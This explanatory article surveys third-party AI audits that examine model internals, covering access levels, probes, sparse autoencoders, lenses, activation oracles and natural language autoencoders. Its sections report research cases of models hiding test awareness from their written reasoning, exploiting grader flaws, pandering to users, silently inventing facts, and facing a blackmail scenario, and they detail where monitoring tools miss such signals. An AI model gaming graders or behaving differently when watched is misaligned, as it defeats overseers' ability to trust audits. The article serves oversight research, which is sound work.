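# Third-party audits of AI systems that examine model internals

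## What an AI audit is and what it means to look inside a model

An AI audit examines an artificial intelligence system, or the company that builds it, against claims or standards written down beforehand. In a third-party audit, the examiner is independent of both the developer and the developer's customers. The systems range from software that ranks job applicants to general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as models that can perform a variety of tasks, such as producing text and images or operating a computer. Some laws now call for audits, and some AI companies have invited outside examiners voluntarily.

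An auditor can test an AI model from the outside, by giving it inputs and judging its outputs, or look inside it, by examining the numbers it computes while turning an input into an output. Looking inside requires specialised tools and access that developers seldom give, so its value depends on what the tools can reliably show.

### Audits, evaluations and red teams

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines an audit as obtaining information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils "specified requirements". Someone must set those requirements before the audit starts so the auditor knows what information to collect. *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), applies the same idea to algorithms, where an audit compares how a product actually behaves with what people have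 said it should do.

"Evaluation" is a looser term than "audit". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or its developer, and reserves "verification" for confirming one specific claim. An audit can contain both. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) treats the audit as the formal process and the evaluation as the test procedure within it, such as a benchmark (a fixed set of scored questions). A benchmark score of 83% is therefore an evaluation result, and it becomes audit evidence once someone has set the required score in advance and an auditor has to determine whether the system reached it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) requires an audit to end in an outcome such as pass or fail, whereas a risk assessment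 can end in an open list of concerns.

Red-teaming, by contrast, is defined by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often together with the developer. A red team can show that a system has a flaw, but failing to find one does not show that the system meets any standard. This is one reason *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends pairing the exercise with wider testing.

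A company can do all of this to itself. Lam and colleagues class such internal audits as self-assessment, and they include work by hired outsiders if there are no robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. Sources define the parties to an audit differently. Under the ISO/IEC scheme, the first party provides the product, the second party has a user's interest in it, and the third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. A consultant whom the developer controls still does first-party work. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), however, "second-party" means an evaluator under contract, so the same consultant would be a second party. Sources disagree even more about government agencies. ISO/IEC lists consumer-protection regulators among its second parties, Raji and colleagues treat a US drug regulator checking a medical AI tool as a third party, and NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics*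 puts government in a separate category.

A report can call its auditor an "independent third party" even if the developer chose and paid the firm. Lam and colleagues offer a workable test of independence. The auditor must either have no contract with the audited company or be paid by it under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. They also require formal access to the system, which excludes journalists and academics who investigate a product without its maker's cooperation. Raji and colleagues make the same distinction, but they credit these outsiders with some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic bias.

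### From text to numbers and back

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. In a large model, each list is thousands of numbers long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer brings in information from earlier tokens, transforms the result, and adds it to the list that came in. The lists that the layers compute are called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which describes one tool for reading activations, calls them the "numbers in the middle" between the words that enter and the words that leave.

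After the last layer, the model computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by their sum. If the vocabulary held only "yes", "no" and "maybe", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next token.

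The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights, and they then stay the same across conversations, while the activations change with every text. A copy of the weights is, for practical purposes, a copy of the model.

A gradient is a list of slopes that shows how much a chosen quantity would change if each of many numbers moved a little. During training, the quantity is the model's prediction error and the numbers are its weights, which the training software adjusts slightly to reduce the error. An auditor can instead hold the weights fixed and calculate the gradient of the probability of a forbidden answer with respect to the input. This gradient indicates which changes to the input would raise that probability fastest.

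Examining a model's internals is different from reading its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer. An auditor may learn a good deal from reading this reasoning, but it is text the model produced and may not match the activations. Anthropic reported signs in the activations of its Claude models that they had recognised they were being tested (evaluation awareness) in cases where their written reasoning never mentioned it.

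### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Black-box access covers inputs and outputs only. Grey-box access adds some signals, such as output probabilities or reasoning text. White-box access reaches the model's internals (activations, gradients or weights). The terms come from software testing and security, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) works out what each level allows an AI auditor to do. The table lists the main items.

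| What the auditor can do | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run test questions and write trick prompts by hand | yes | yes | yes |
| Search for harmful inputs with output probabilities as a guide | no | yes | yes |
| Search for harmful inputs with gradients as a guide | no | no | yes |
| Read activations, or alter them | no | no | yes |
| Train the model a little further (fine-tuning) and see what emerges | no | no | yes |

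Casper and colleagues define two further kinds of access. An auditor with "de facto white-box" access can run any of these procedures on the model but cannot copy its weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor could have all of a model's weights and still not know what data it was trained on.

Other writers define these access levels differently, and they disagree most about grey-box access. Brundage and colleagues count chain of thought as a grey-box signal. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, include it in black-box access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, a grey-box investigator has server logs, system prompts and records of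 the software tools that a model used, but no access to the model's internals. A reader therefore learns rather little from the label "grey-box" alone, and more from a list of what the auditor received.

### The 2024 case for looking inside

When Casper and colleagues published their paper in June 2024, every publicly known outside audit of a leading proprietary model had been black-box. Some in the industry preferred black-box audits. The paper cites Google, which told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than "direct access to source code".

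The main objection to output-only testing is that it covers too few inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts, so an auditor can try only a tiny fraction and chooses them by hunch. Such testing can reveal faults but cannot prove that there are none. It is worst at finding faults that ordinary test questions do not expose, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Casper and colleagues also worried that a developer who knows the test questions can patch the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Nor can an outside tester easily separate the parts of a system. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and those are very different safety properties.

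The paper argues that white-box access helps auditors find attacks, meaning inputs designed to make the system fail. A gradient shows directly how to change an input to make an attack more effective, which a black-box attacker has to estimate through many queries. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading models of the time, came from running a gradient-guided search on an openly available model and reusing the resulting text on the closed one. Those attackers succeeded without white-box access to their actual targets, as the paper acknowledges. It also acknowledges that gradients are awkward to use on text, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount as the brightness of a pixel can, and that some black-box methods were competitive against language models. But it claims that the two approaches find different failures, since gradient searches turn up strings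 of apparent gibberish that no human tester would think to type.

Their other argument concerned diagnosis, which they illustrated with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user. An auditor might want to know whether a model changes its answers once a user has mentioned being conservative or liberal. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples and look for pandering, but access to the model's activations lets the auditor train a classifier to tell from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier could do this, Casper and colleagues reasoned, that would be stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way.

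The example shows less than it seems to, because a model that has just processed the words "as a conservative" will almost certainly carry some trace of them in its activations. The classifier will therefore usually succeed, but its success does not show that the trace affects the answer. If it fails, a better classifier might still have worked. Casper and colleagues themselves called such methods imperfect. The example does show that an auditor who has read a model's activations still needs an experiment to explain its behaviour.

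Practice has changed unevenly since 2024. Anthropic read activations during first-party, pre-release audits of two 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues both still described black-box access as the common case for outside auditors.

### One invented audit, step by step

Auditors who read internals often use a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations that scores each reply for some property, such as dishonesty. Two figures describe how well a probe works. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that score above a chosen cut-off and so are wrongly flagged. If a probe flags 10 out of 1,000 honest replies, the rate is 1%. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, is the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An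 AUROC of 0.9 means the dishonest reply scores higher in 90% of such pairs. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

The following audit is fictional, as are its numbers.

1. The developer of a customer-service assistant makes a claim: "this model does not deceive users". Nobody can test that as it stands. The developer and the auditor settle on a narrower version. The model must not leave a customer with a false belief about the contract, through a false statement or an omission, on any point where it answers correctly when asked neutrally. The last condition separates deception from ignorance.

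2. They agree on the test before the auditor touches the model. It consists of 2,000 conversations in which the model has instructions to stop customers from leaving. The claim fails if the auditor confirms deception in more than two of them. The plan also names the probe and its cut-off score, at which earlier trials on other conversations gave a false positive rate of 1%.

3. The developer gives white-box access to the exact version that customers will use. The auditor can read and alter activations on the developer's computers but cannot take the weights away. The developer also hands over a description of how it trained the model.

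4. The auditor reads the internals. Human reviewers have already gone through the 2,000 replies and found no false sentence in any of them. The probe flags 60. Honest replies alone should have produced about 20 flags, so there is a surplus, although the scores cannot reveal which flags belong to it. Most of the flagged replies turn out to concern early cancellation, and they leave out the cancellation fee.

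5. A flag is a lead, so the auditor runs a confirming experiment. The probe relies on a particular direction in the activations, that is, a particular pattern across the list of numbers. The auditor removes that direction and reruns the 60 conversations, and in 37 of them the assistant now mentions the fee. Removing a random direction of the same size changes almost nothing, which rules out the dull explanation that any disturbance would have altered the replies. Asked neutrally, the unaltered model states the fee correctly in all 37 cases.

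6. The auditor reports that the claim fails for this version of the model, in conversations about cancellation, and sets out the access, the cut-off score and the control experiment. The report makes no statement about the model's honesty on other subjects, because nobody tested it.

Real audits have good reason to include the fifth step. Anthropic warns that its tool for putting activations into words sometimes adds details that were not in the conversation, and its researchers try to corroborate a finding by independent methods before fully trusting it.

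Reporting is the least developed part of existing practice. Staufer and colleagues want every report to cover who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They scored 20 evaluation reports on leading models from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The average score was 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment.

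Lam and colleagues recommend a different division of labour, in which the developer runs the tests and the auditor checks the evidence against fixed criteria, partly because an auditor who runs the tests would be judging their own work. They accept that direct testing by the auditor may protect better against rubber-stamping. That protection matters a lot in audits that examine model internals, because the choice of probe, cut-off and control experiment can determine the result, and an auditor who sees only the developer's evidence has to take those choices largely on trust.

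## Tools that read a model's internal state

An auditor who records a model's activations gets lists of thousands of unlabeled numbers. Four kinds of tool turn these numbers into something a person can interpret. A probe returns a score for one property, such as dishonesty. A sparse autoencoder returns a list of active features, a lens returns words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, and an activation verbalizer returns a description in ordinary sentences. The outputs get easier to read but harder to verify, roughly in that order.

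### Probes

To build a probe, an auditor starts with examples that are already labeled, which for a lie probe are honest replies and lies. The auditor runs the model on all of them and records the activations at one layer.

The simplest probe needs only two averages. In a model whose activations contain two numbers instead of thousands, honest replies might average (1, 0) and lies (3, 2), so the direction from honesty to lying is the difference, (2, 2). To score an activation, the auditor multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. The honest average scores 2×1 + 2×0 = 2 and the lying average scores 2×3 + 2×2 = 10, so the midpoint threshold is 6. A new reply with the activation (3, 1) scores 2×3 + 2×1 = 8, so the probe flags it.

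Averages don't show how much individual replies vary. An honest reply at (2, 1.5) would score 7, and the probe would wrongly flag it. A threshold of 7.5 would avoid this error, but a threshold of 9 would also miss the suspicious reply. The auditor therefore has to measure how often the probe flags honest replies and how often it misses lies, using new examples, before choosing a threshold. The probe can also fail because different lies cancel out in the average. If half the lies were at (3, 2) and half at (−1, −2), their average would be (1, 0), the same as for honest replies, and the probe would find no direction separating the two.

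The choice of examples usually matters more than the arithmetic. If most of the lies are about money and most of the honest replies are about the weather, the direction will partly separate money from weather, and the probe will flag honest talk about prices. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, points out that a probe can also pick up information that the model carries but does not use.

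Small samples can also make a probe look more accurate than it is. Each activation contains thousands of numbers, so with few examples, some direction will separate almost any two groups. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) trained a probe to recognise reasoning in which a model had adjusted its answer to suit the user. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.77, but they tested it on its training examples and warn that the figure is probably too high.

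Few tools answer a narrow question better than a probe. Probes take very little compute to run, so an auditor can score every token of a long transcript. Their main limitation is that each one measures a single property, which someone has to think of beforehand.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns from unlabelled activations to express each one as a sum of a few features from a dictionary. The dictionary usually holds many more features than the activation has numbers. The encoder takes an activation *x* and computes a strength for every feature. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to rebuild the activation.

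- Encoder: *f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)
- Decoder: *x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂
- Loss: ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in *f*)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *b* to make the loss small. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty, weighted by the constant λ, that pushes most strengths to zero.

Suppose the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (4, 3). The first two features can rebuild it with strengths 4 and 3, which add up to 7. The third can rebuild it alone with strength 5. Both reconstructions are exact, but the single feature has the lower penalty, so training favours it. With λ at 0.1, the best strength is 4.95 rather than 5, because the reduction lowers the penalty by more than it raises the error. Some newer designs avoid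 this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the few strongest features.

After training, the features have numbers but no names. To label one, a person or a language model reads the passages on which it is most active and describes what they have in common. If they are all recipes with chocolate, the label might be "chocolate in recipes". Such a label describes the inputs that activate a feature but can miss how the feature affects the rest of the model's computation. In *Query Lens*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) say that reliable labelling is still a challenge. Their method considers both the inputs that activate a feature and the outputs it promotes, including effects that pass through later parts of the model.

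A more serious criticism is that an autoencoder has features only for concepts that its training data made worth learning, and it is hard to tell which ones are missing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on generic text and applied it to a model with a planted objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the automated grader used to train it. The autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of a flawed grader that connected them. Earlier researchers had succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the documents that planted the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that this autoencoder may have worked partly as a search engine for those documents.

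One argument for sparse autoencoders is their simplicity. The encoder and decoder are little more than matrix multiplications, so they are less able to add false content than a tool that writes prose. This makes the features useful for checking other tools. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Features for "ends in 91" were already active while it processed the question, and an analysis of their effects showed that they outweighed the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. The model had worked out the sum itself and relied on that answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls sparse autoencoders valuable and presents early work on a "turn-averaged" version.

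An active feature with a well-tested label is a useful lead for auditors, but the absence of a feature for deception is very weak evidence that the model does not deceive.

### The logit lens and the J-lens

A language model computes its token scores, or logits, by multiplying its final activation by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix. The logit lens applies this step to one activation from an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there, and returns a ranked list of tokens.

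The logit lens can be wrong because earlier layers may not store information in the form that the last step expects. For example, a model might have a vocabulary of only "cat" and "dog", where the first number of the final activation is the score for "cat" and the second is the score for "dog". The logit lens would convert an intermediate activation of (1, 2) into a 73% probability for "dog". But if the later layers swap the two numbers, the model's output will favor "cat".

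The J-lens, short for Jacobian lens, corrects for such changes. *Verbalizable Representations* introduced it and describes the calculation. For each layer, the researchers compute how much a tiny change in each number of an activation alters each number at the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. These slopes form a matrix, the Jacobian, which they average over many positions in 1,000 text prompts to get a single matrix *J* for the layer. The lens multiplies an activation by *J* before applying the usual last step:

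lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*))

Here *W* is the unembedding matrix, "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and "softmax" is the formula that turns scores into probabilities. In the toy example, *J* would swap the two numbers back, and the lens would return "cat". The logit lens is the special case in which *J* changes nothing. Averaging over many prompts separates what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from what it led to on one prompt.

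When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones. In another test, a user mentioned having taken some Tylenol. Before the model had finished reading the message, the lens showed "safe" when the dose was 1,000 mg and "dangerous" when it was 8,000 mg. The tuned lens, an older alternative, learns its matrix by matching the model's final output. It tended to show the answer without the intermediate steps, which makes it poorly suited to finding unspoken reasoning.

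Outside evidence is mixed but mostly favourable. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, reports a successful replication on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Its author expects the lens to help auditors come up with hypotheses, but also to produce many false positives. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that replication failed on a much older and smaller model. The lens may work only on larger models, but two attempts are too few to establish that.

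Some failures follow from the lens's design. It can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, those from the last few only predict the next word, and some lists from the layers in between make no sense. The lens also captures at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses the single-token limit by scoring whole candidate phrases against an activation, but the method still has to be given the candidates.

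### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about activations in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to read. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as "Is this positive sentiment?", and one placeholder for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the imported activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the placeholder:

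*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

The formula rescales the imported activation *v* to the length of *h*, then adds the two. For example, if *h* is (3, 4), its length is 5, so a *v* of (0, 10) shrinks to (0, 5) and the sum is (3, 9). This rescaling lets one oracle accept activations of very different sizes.

The training set held about a million examples of three types. In the first, the oracle answered questions about a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the third, it predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the place the activations came from, a task that needs no human labels. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 for one with 70 billion.

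A good way to test an oracle is to ask for information that the text does not contain. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues used models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read internals. They also trained models on the biographies of 100 invented people and gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. It answered questions about that person's tastes correctly about 14% of the time on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. These results show that the oracle extracts real information from activations. But on one of three secret-keeping tasks, a prompting trick that needed no access to internals outperformed it. The oracle also often guessed wrong and gave an answer even when its confidence was low.

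Jakkli and colleagues then tried the released oracles on tasks closer to safety work. About half of the answers in one set were vague or generic. Correct answers were also in doubt, because the oracles had been trained mostly to predict nearby words. An oracle might simply recover the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, a failure known as text inversion. To test for this, the researchers collected 54 neutral snippets, such as "No, because it's a", which a model had written both for complete maths problems and for problems with a key fact missing. The words were identical, but the model's internal state should have differed. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported that something was missing in 59% of the cases where nothing was.

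An oracle can also answer from facts in its own weights instead of the activations it is given. Chinese models often withhold facts about politically sensitive events, and Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle what one such model was withholding. The oracle sometimes revealed more without the model's activations than with them. It was a fine-tuned copy of the same model and had the same facts in its weights.

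Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, think part of the criticism reflects poor scoring. On one sycophancy task, the original oracle answered "No" to almost every question and got 50% right, the chance rate. But it tended to give "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, and its AUROC was 0.83. Poor scoring does not explain all of the criticism, since Jakkli and colleagues had used AUROC in their own sycophancy test and got only 0.60, from 20 prompts. Bauer and colleagues also retrained the oracle with better questions and activations from several layers. Its score on their benchmark, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.24 to 0.44. They describe the gain in capability as marginal and say the oracle still hallucinates frequently.

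Their easiest remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if it comes up at least eight times. On the secret-word task this raised accuracy from 47% to 94%, but only 19% of the items passed the filter. Out of 100 questions, the auditor would get about 18 correct answers and one wrong one, and would lose nearly 30 correct answers that the unfiltered oracle gave. Agreement also doesn't protect against a consistent bias. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle to predict the results of sums, it kept answering "10" and "12" whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369.

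### Natural language autoencoders

Part of an oracle's training depends on questions with known answers, and there are few such questions about a model's internal states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this problem by using two copies of the audited model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of up to a few hundred words. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. A description earns a high reward if the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so nobody needs to know the right description in advance.

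In the first stage of training, another language model reads snippets of text and summarizes what a model would probably be attending to at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. In the second stage, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction error more likely. The reconstructor continues training on the new descriptions. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting style helps keep the text readable.

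The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.1, the fraction is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8. The tools reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. The researchers worried that the two copies might develop a private code, so they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

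Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, show that the descriptions can hold information the model will not state. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to guess an author's age group or native language, or the period of a book. It was nearly always more accurate when reading descriptions of its own activations than when reading the text itself. They also gave the model impossible clerical tasks, and it sometimes invented a fact without disclosing it. Some descriptions of the passages with inventions included phrases like "mock license records". Their test for inventions wrongly flagged only about 1% of transcripts that had none.

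The tool is slow, though, because it writes around 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to sample tokens, and they miss things as a result. In a test where a model could blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Descriptions of 50 random tokens per reply revealed this suspicion less often than the model stated it, and even descriptions of tokens right next to the statement showed no sign of it. Averaging the activations over a longer stretch takes less computation. Bazzani and Mossing found that this makes a signal easier to detect when it lasts throughout a passage, such as an invented record, but harder to detect when it appears at a single token.

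A verbalizer's output also depends on which layer it is trained on. For the model that exploited its grader, the output included the grader's flaws when the verbalizer was trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint, but only particular habits when it was trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through.

### How a fluent description can be false

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the source text stated that Jonn Hart was a stage name and that the man's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that the passage was about someone's real name, but it included three different names, all wrong.

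The reward can favor a false description if the reconstructor can still recover the activation from it. Suppose the verbalizer habitually writes "mentions King Jungjong" whenever a text concerns Korean royal records. The reconstructor will learn to turn that phrase into the right kind of activation. The phrase then works as a label for the topic, and the reward stays high even if the text never mentions the king. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general point that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly.

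Lek and colleagues tested descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. They split the descriptions into separate claims, checked each against the source text, and found that 76% to 93% were unsupported or contradicted. The descriptions still often got the gist right, and a reader who had only the descriptions could answer simple classification questions about the text with 79% to 86% accuracy.

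A claim counted in these percentages can lack support in the text and still be true of the activation, as when it describes a suspicion the model never stated. Names and quotations that contradict the text are errors, but the percentages do not show which of the other claims are invented and which correctly describe the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but Lek and colleagues, who repeated the procedure on three open models, found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

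As a rule of thumb, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust themes more than details, and they trust a claim more if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They also tried deleting one claim at a time to measure how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened it more on average, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to make the descriptions more accurate by adding a short final phase of training, in which a second language model acted as a judge, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Accuracy improved substantially. When they used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague instead. However, they instructed the judge to ignore claims it could not check, including those about the internal state of the model being audited. The final phase therefore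 makes descriptions more reliable about the text, which auditors can already read, but may not improve the claims about internal state, which auditors most want to trust.

### Whether the readings explain behaviour

A true description still may not explain why a model did something. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?* by collecting odd behaviours from ordinary use and editing the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

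They then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The model could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone, and the same was true for two other predictor models. The tools' outputs usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly included the causal link in 0.6% of cases.

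The comparison was demanding because a strong model was reading the transcripts of weaker ones and may have needed little help. The experiment also excluded any tool that alters activations. Still, Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit. They tested whether descriptions could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and neither longer training nor a better design improved the score. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, better tools for reading activations will not provide that information.

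### What an outsider needs to use each tool

Anyone with enough computing power can build all of these tools for a model with published weights. For a closed model, whether that is possible depends on the tool.

| Tool | Data to build it | Gradients through the model or a copy | What the developer of a closed model must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labelled examples of one property | No | Activations |
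| Sparse autoencoder | Unlabelled activations in bulk | No | Bulk activations, or a finished autoencoder |
| Logit lens | None | No | Activations and the model's last step |
| J-lens | Ordinary text | Yes | Gradients and the model's last step, or a finished lens |
| Activation oracle | About a million examples, many made automatically | Yes | A copy to fine-tune, or a finished oracle |
| Natural language autoencoder | Ordinary text and machine-written summaries | Yes | Two copies to train, or a finished tool |

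These tools require very different amounts of resources. According to the invited review, the J-lens works well with only ten prompts of 128 tokens each. For a natural language autoencoder on a model with 27 billion weights, the reinforcement learning alone took 16 high-end GPUs a day and a half. A developer may not have to repeat such training for every version of a model. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues' oracles worked on fine-tuned versions without retraining. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw their autoencoders transfer well too, but did not study this carefully.

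An outside auditor of a closed model can fit its own probe if the developer supplies activations, but will probably have to use the developer's verbalizer. Before relying on the verbalizer, the auditor can test it on texts with known answers and on pairs of passages that begin differently but end in the same words. If it gives both passages the same description, it is probably describing those final words rather than the model's internal state.

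## Tests that change the model

Auditors can also change a model's activations, reasoning text or weights and observe the effect on its behaviour, whereas probes and verbalizers leave the model unchanged. One reason to do this is that newer models can often distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each.

### Evaluation awareness

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the audit overstates its safety. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that asking the model whether it has noticed the test may create that awareness, because the question mentions testing.

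Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview. In the company's automated behavioural audit, an investigator model puts the audited model in invented situations, such as an impending shutdown. The researchers discarded conversations whose set-up mentioned testing or monitoring, then used an activation verbalizer to describe the activations at the token just before each reply. In one conversation, a user of a fictional darknet marketplace tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. The audited model refused and reasoned about nuclear proliferation without mentioning a test, but the verbalizer's output included "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

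In these conversations, 83.0% of turns showed no awareness, 9.4% were unclear and 7.6% showed awareness in some form. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) that awareness was found only inside the model in 6.5% of turns and stated in words in 0.8%. The small remainder probably showed both. Anthropic later applied natural language autoencoders to Claude Opus 4.6 and found signs of awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model did not mention a test in any of them.

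| Where Anthropic looked | Internal signs of awareness | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, behavioural audit | 6.5% | Turns |
| The same audit | About 29% | Separate conversations |
| Mythos Preview, coding sessions inside Anthropic | 0.3% | Turns |
| Opus 4.6, test of destructive coding actions | 16% | Transcripts |
| Opus 4.6, a standard coding benchmark | 26% | Problems |
| Opus 4.6, real conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% | Conversations |

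The 6.5% and 16% figures count different things in different models, so the rise does not show that awareness grew. The 16% also depends on how many tokens the researchers sampled. They sampled 50 per transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any one token mentioned an evaluation. If each description had an independent 0.35% chance of doing so, 16% of transcripts would be counted. The figure is useful for comparing one test with another, but it does not measure how convinced the model was that it was being evaluated.

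The low rates in real use are some evidence that the tools do not flag everything. But Anthropic cautions that false alarms could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes. Anthropic also built a probe for awareness in Mythos Preview, but it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

Nguyen and colleagues had more success with a probe on an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. It separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for prompt length alone. A probe built only from the difference between "yes" and "no" answers, with no context about testing, still reached 0.682, so part of the signal may have little to do with testing. Across four sets of deception tests, the main probe classed every prompt in one set as test-like but only 37% in another, whose short entries resembled real situations. An auditor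 could use these scores to find unrealistic tests before relying on their results.

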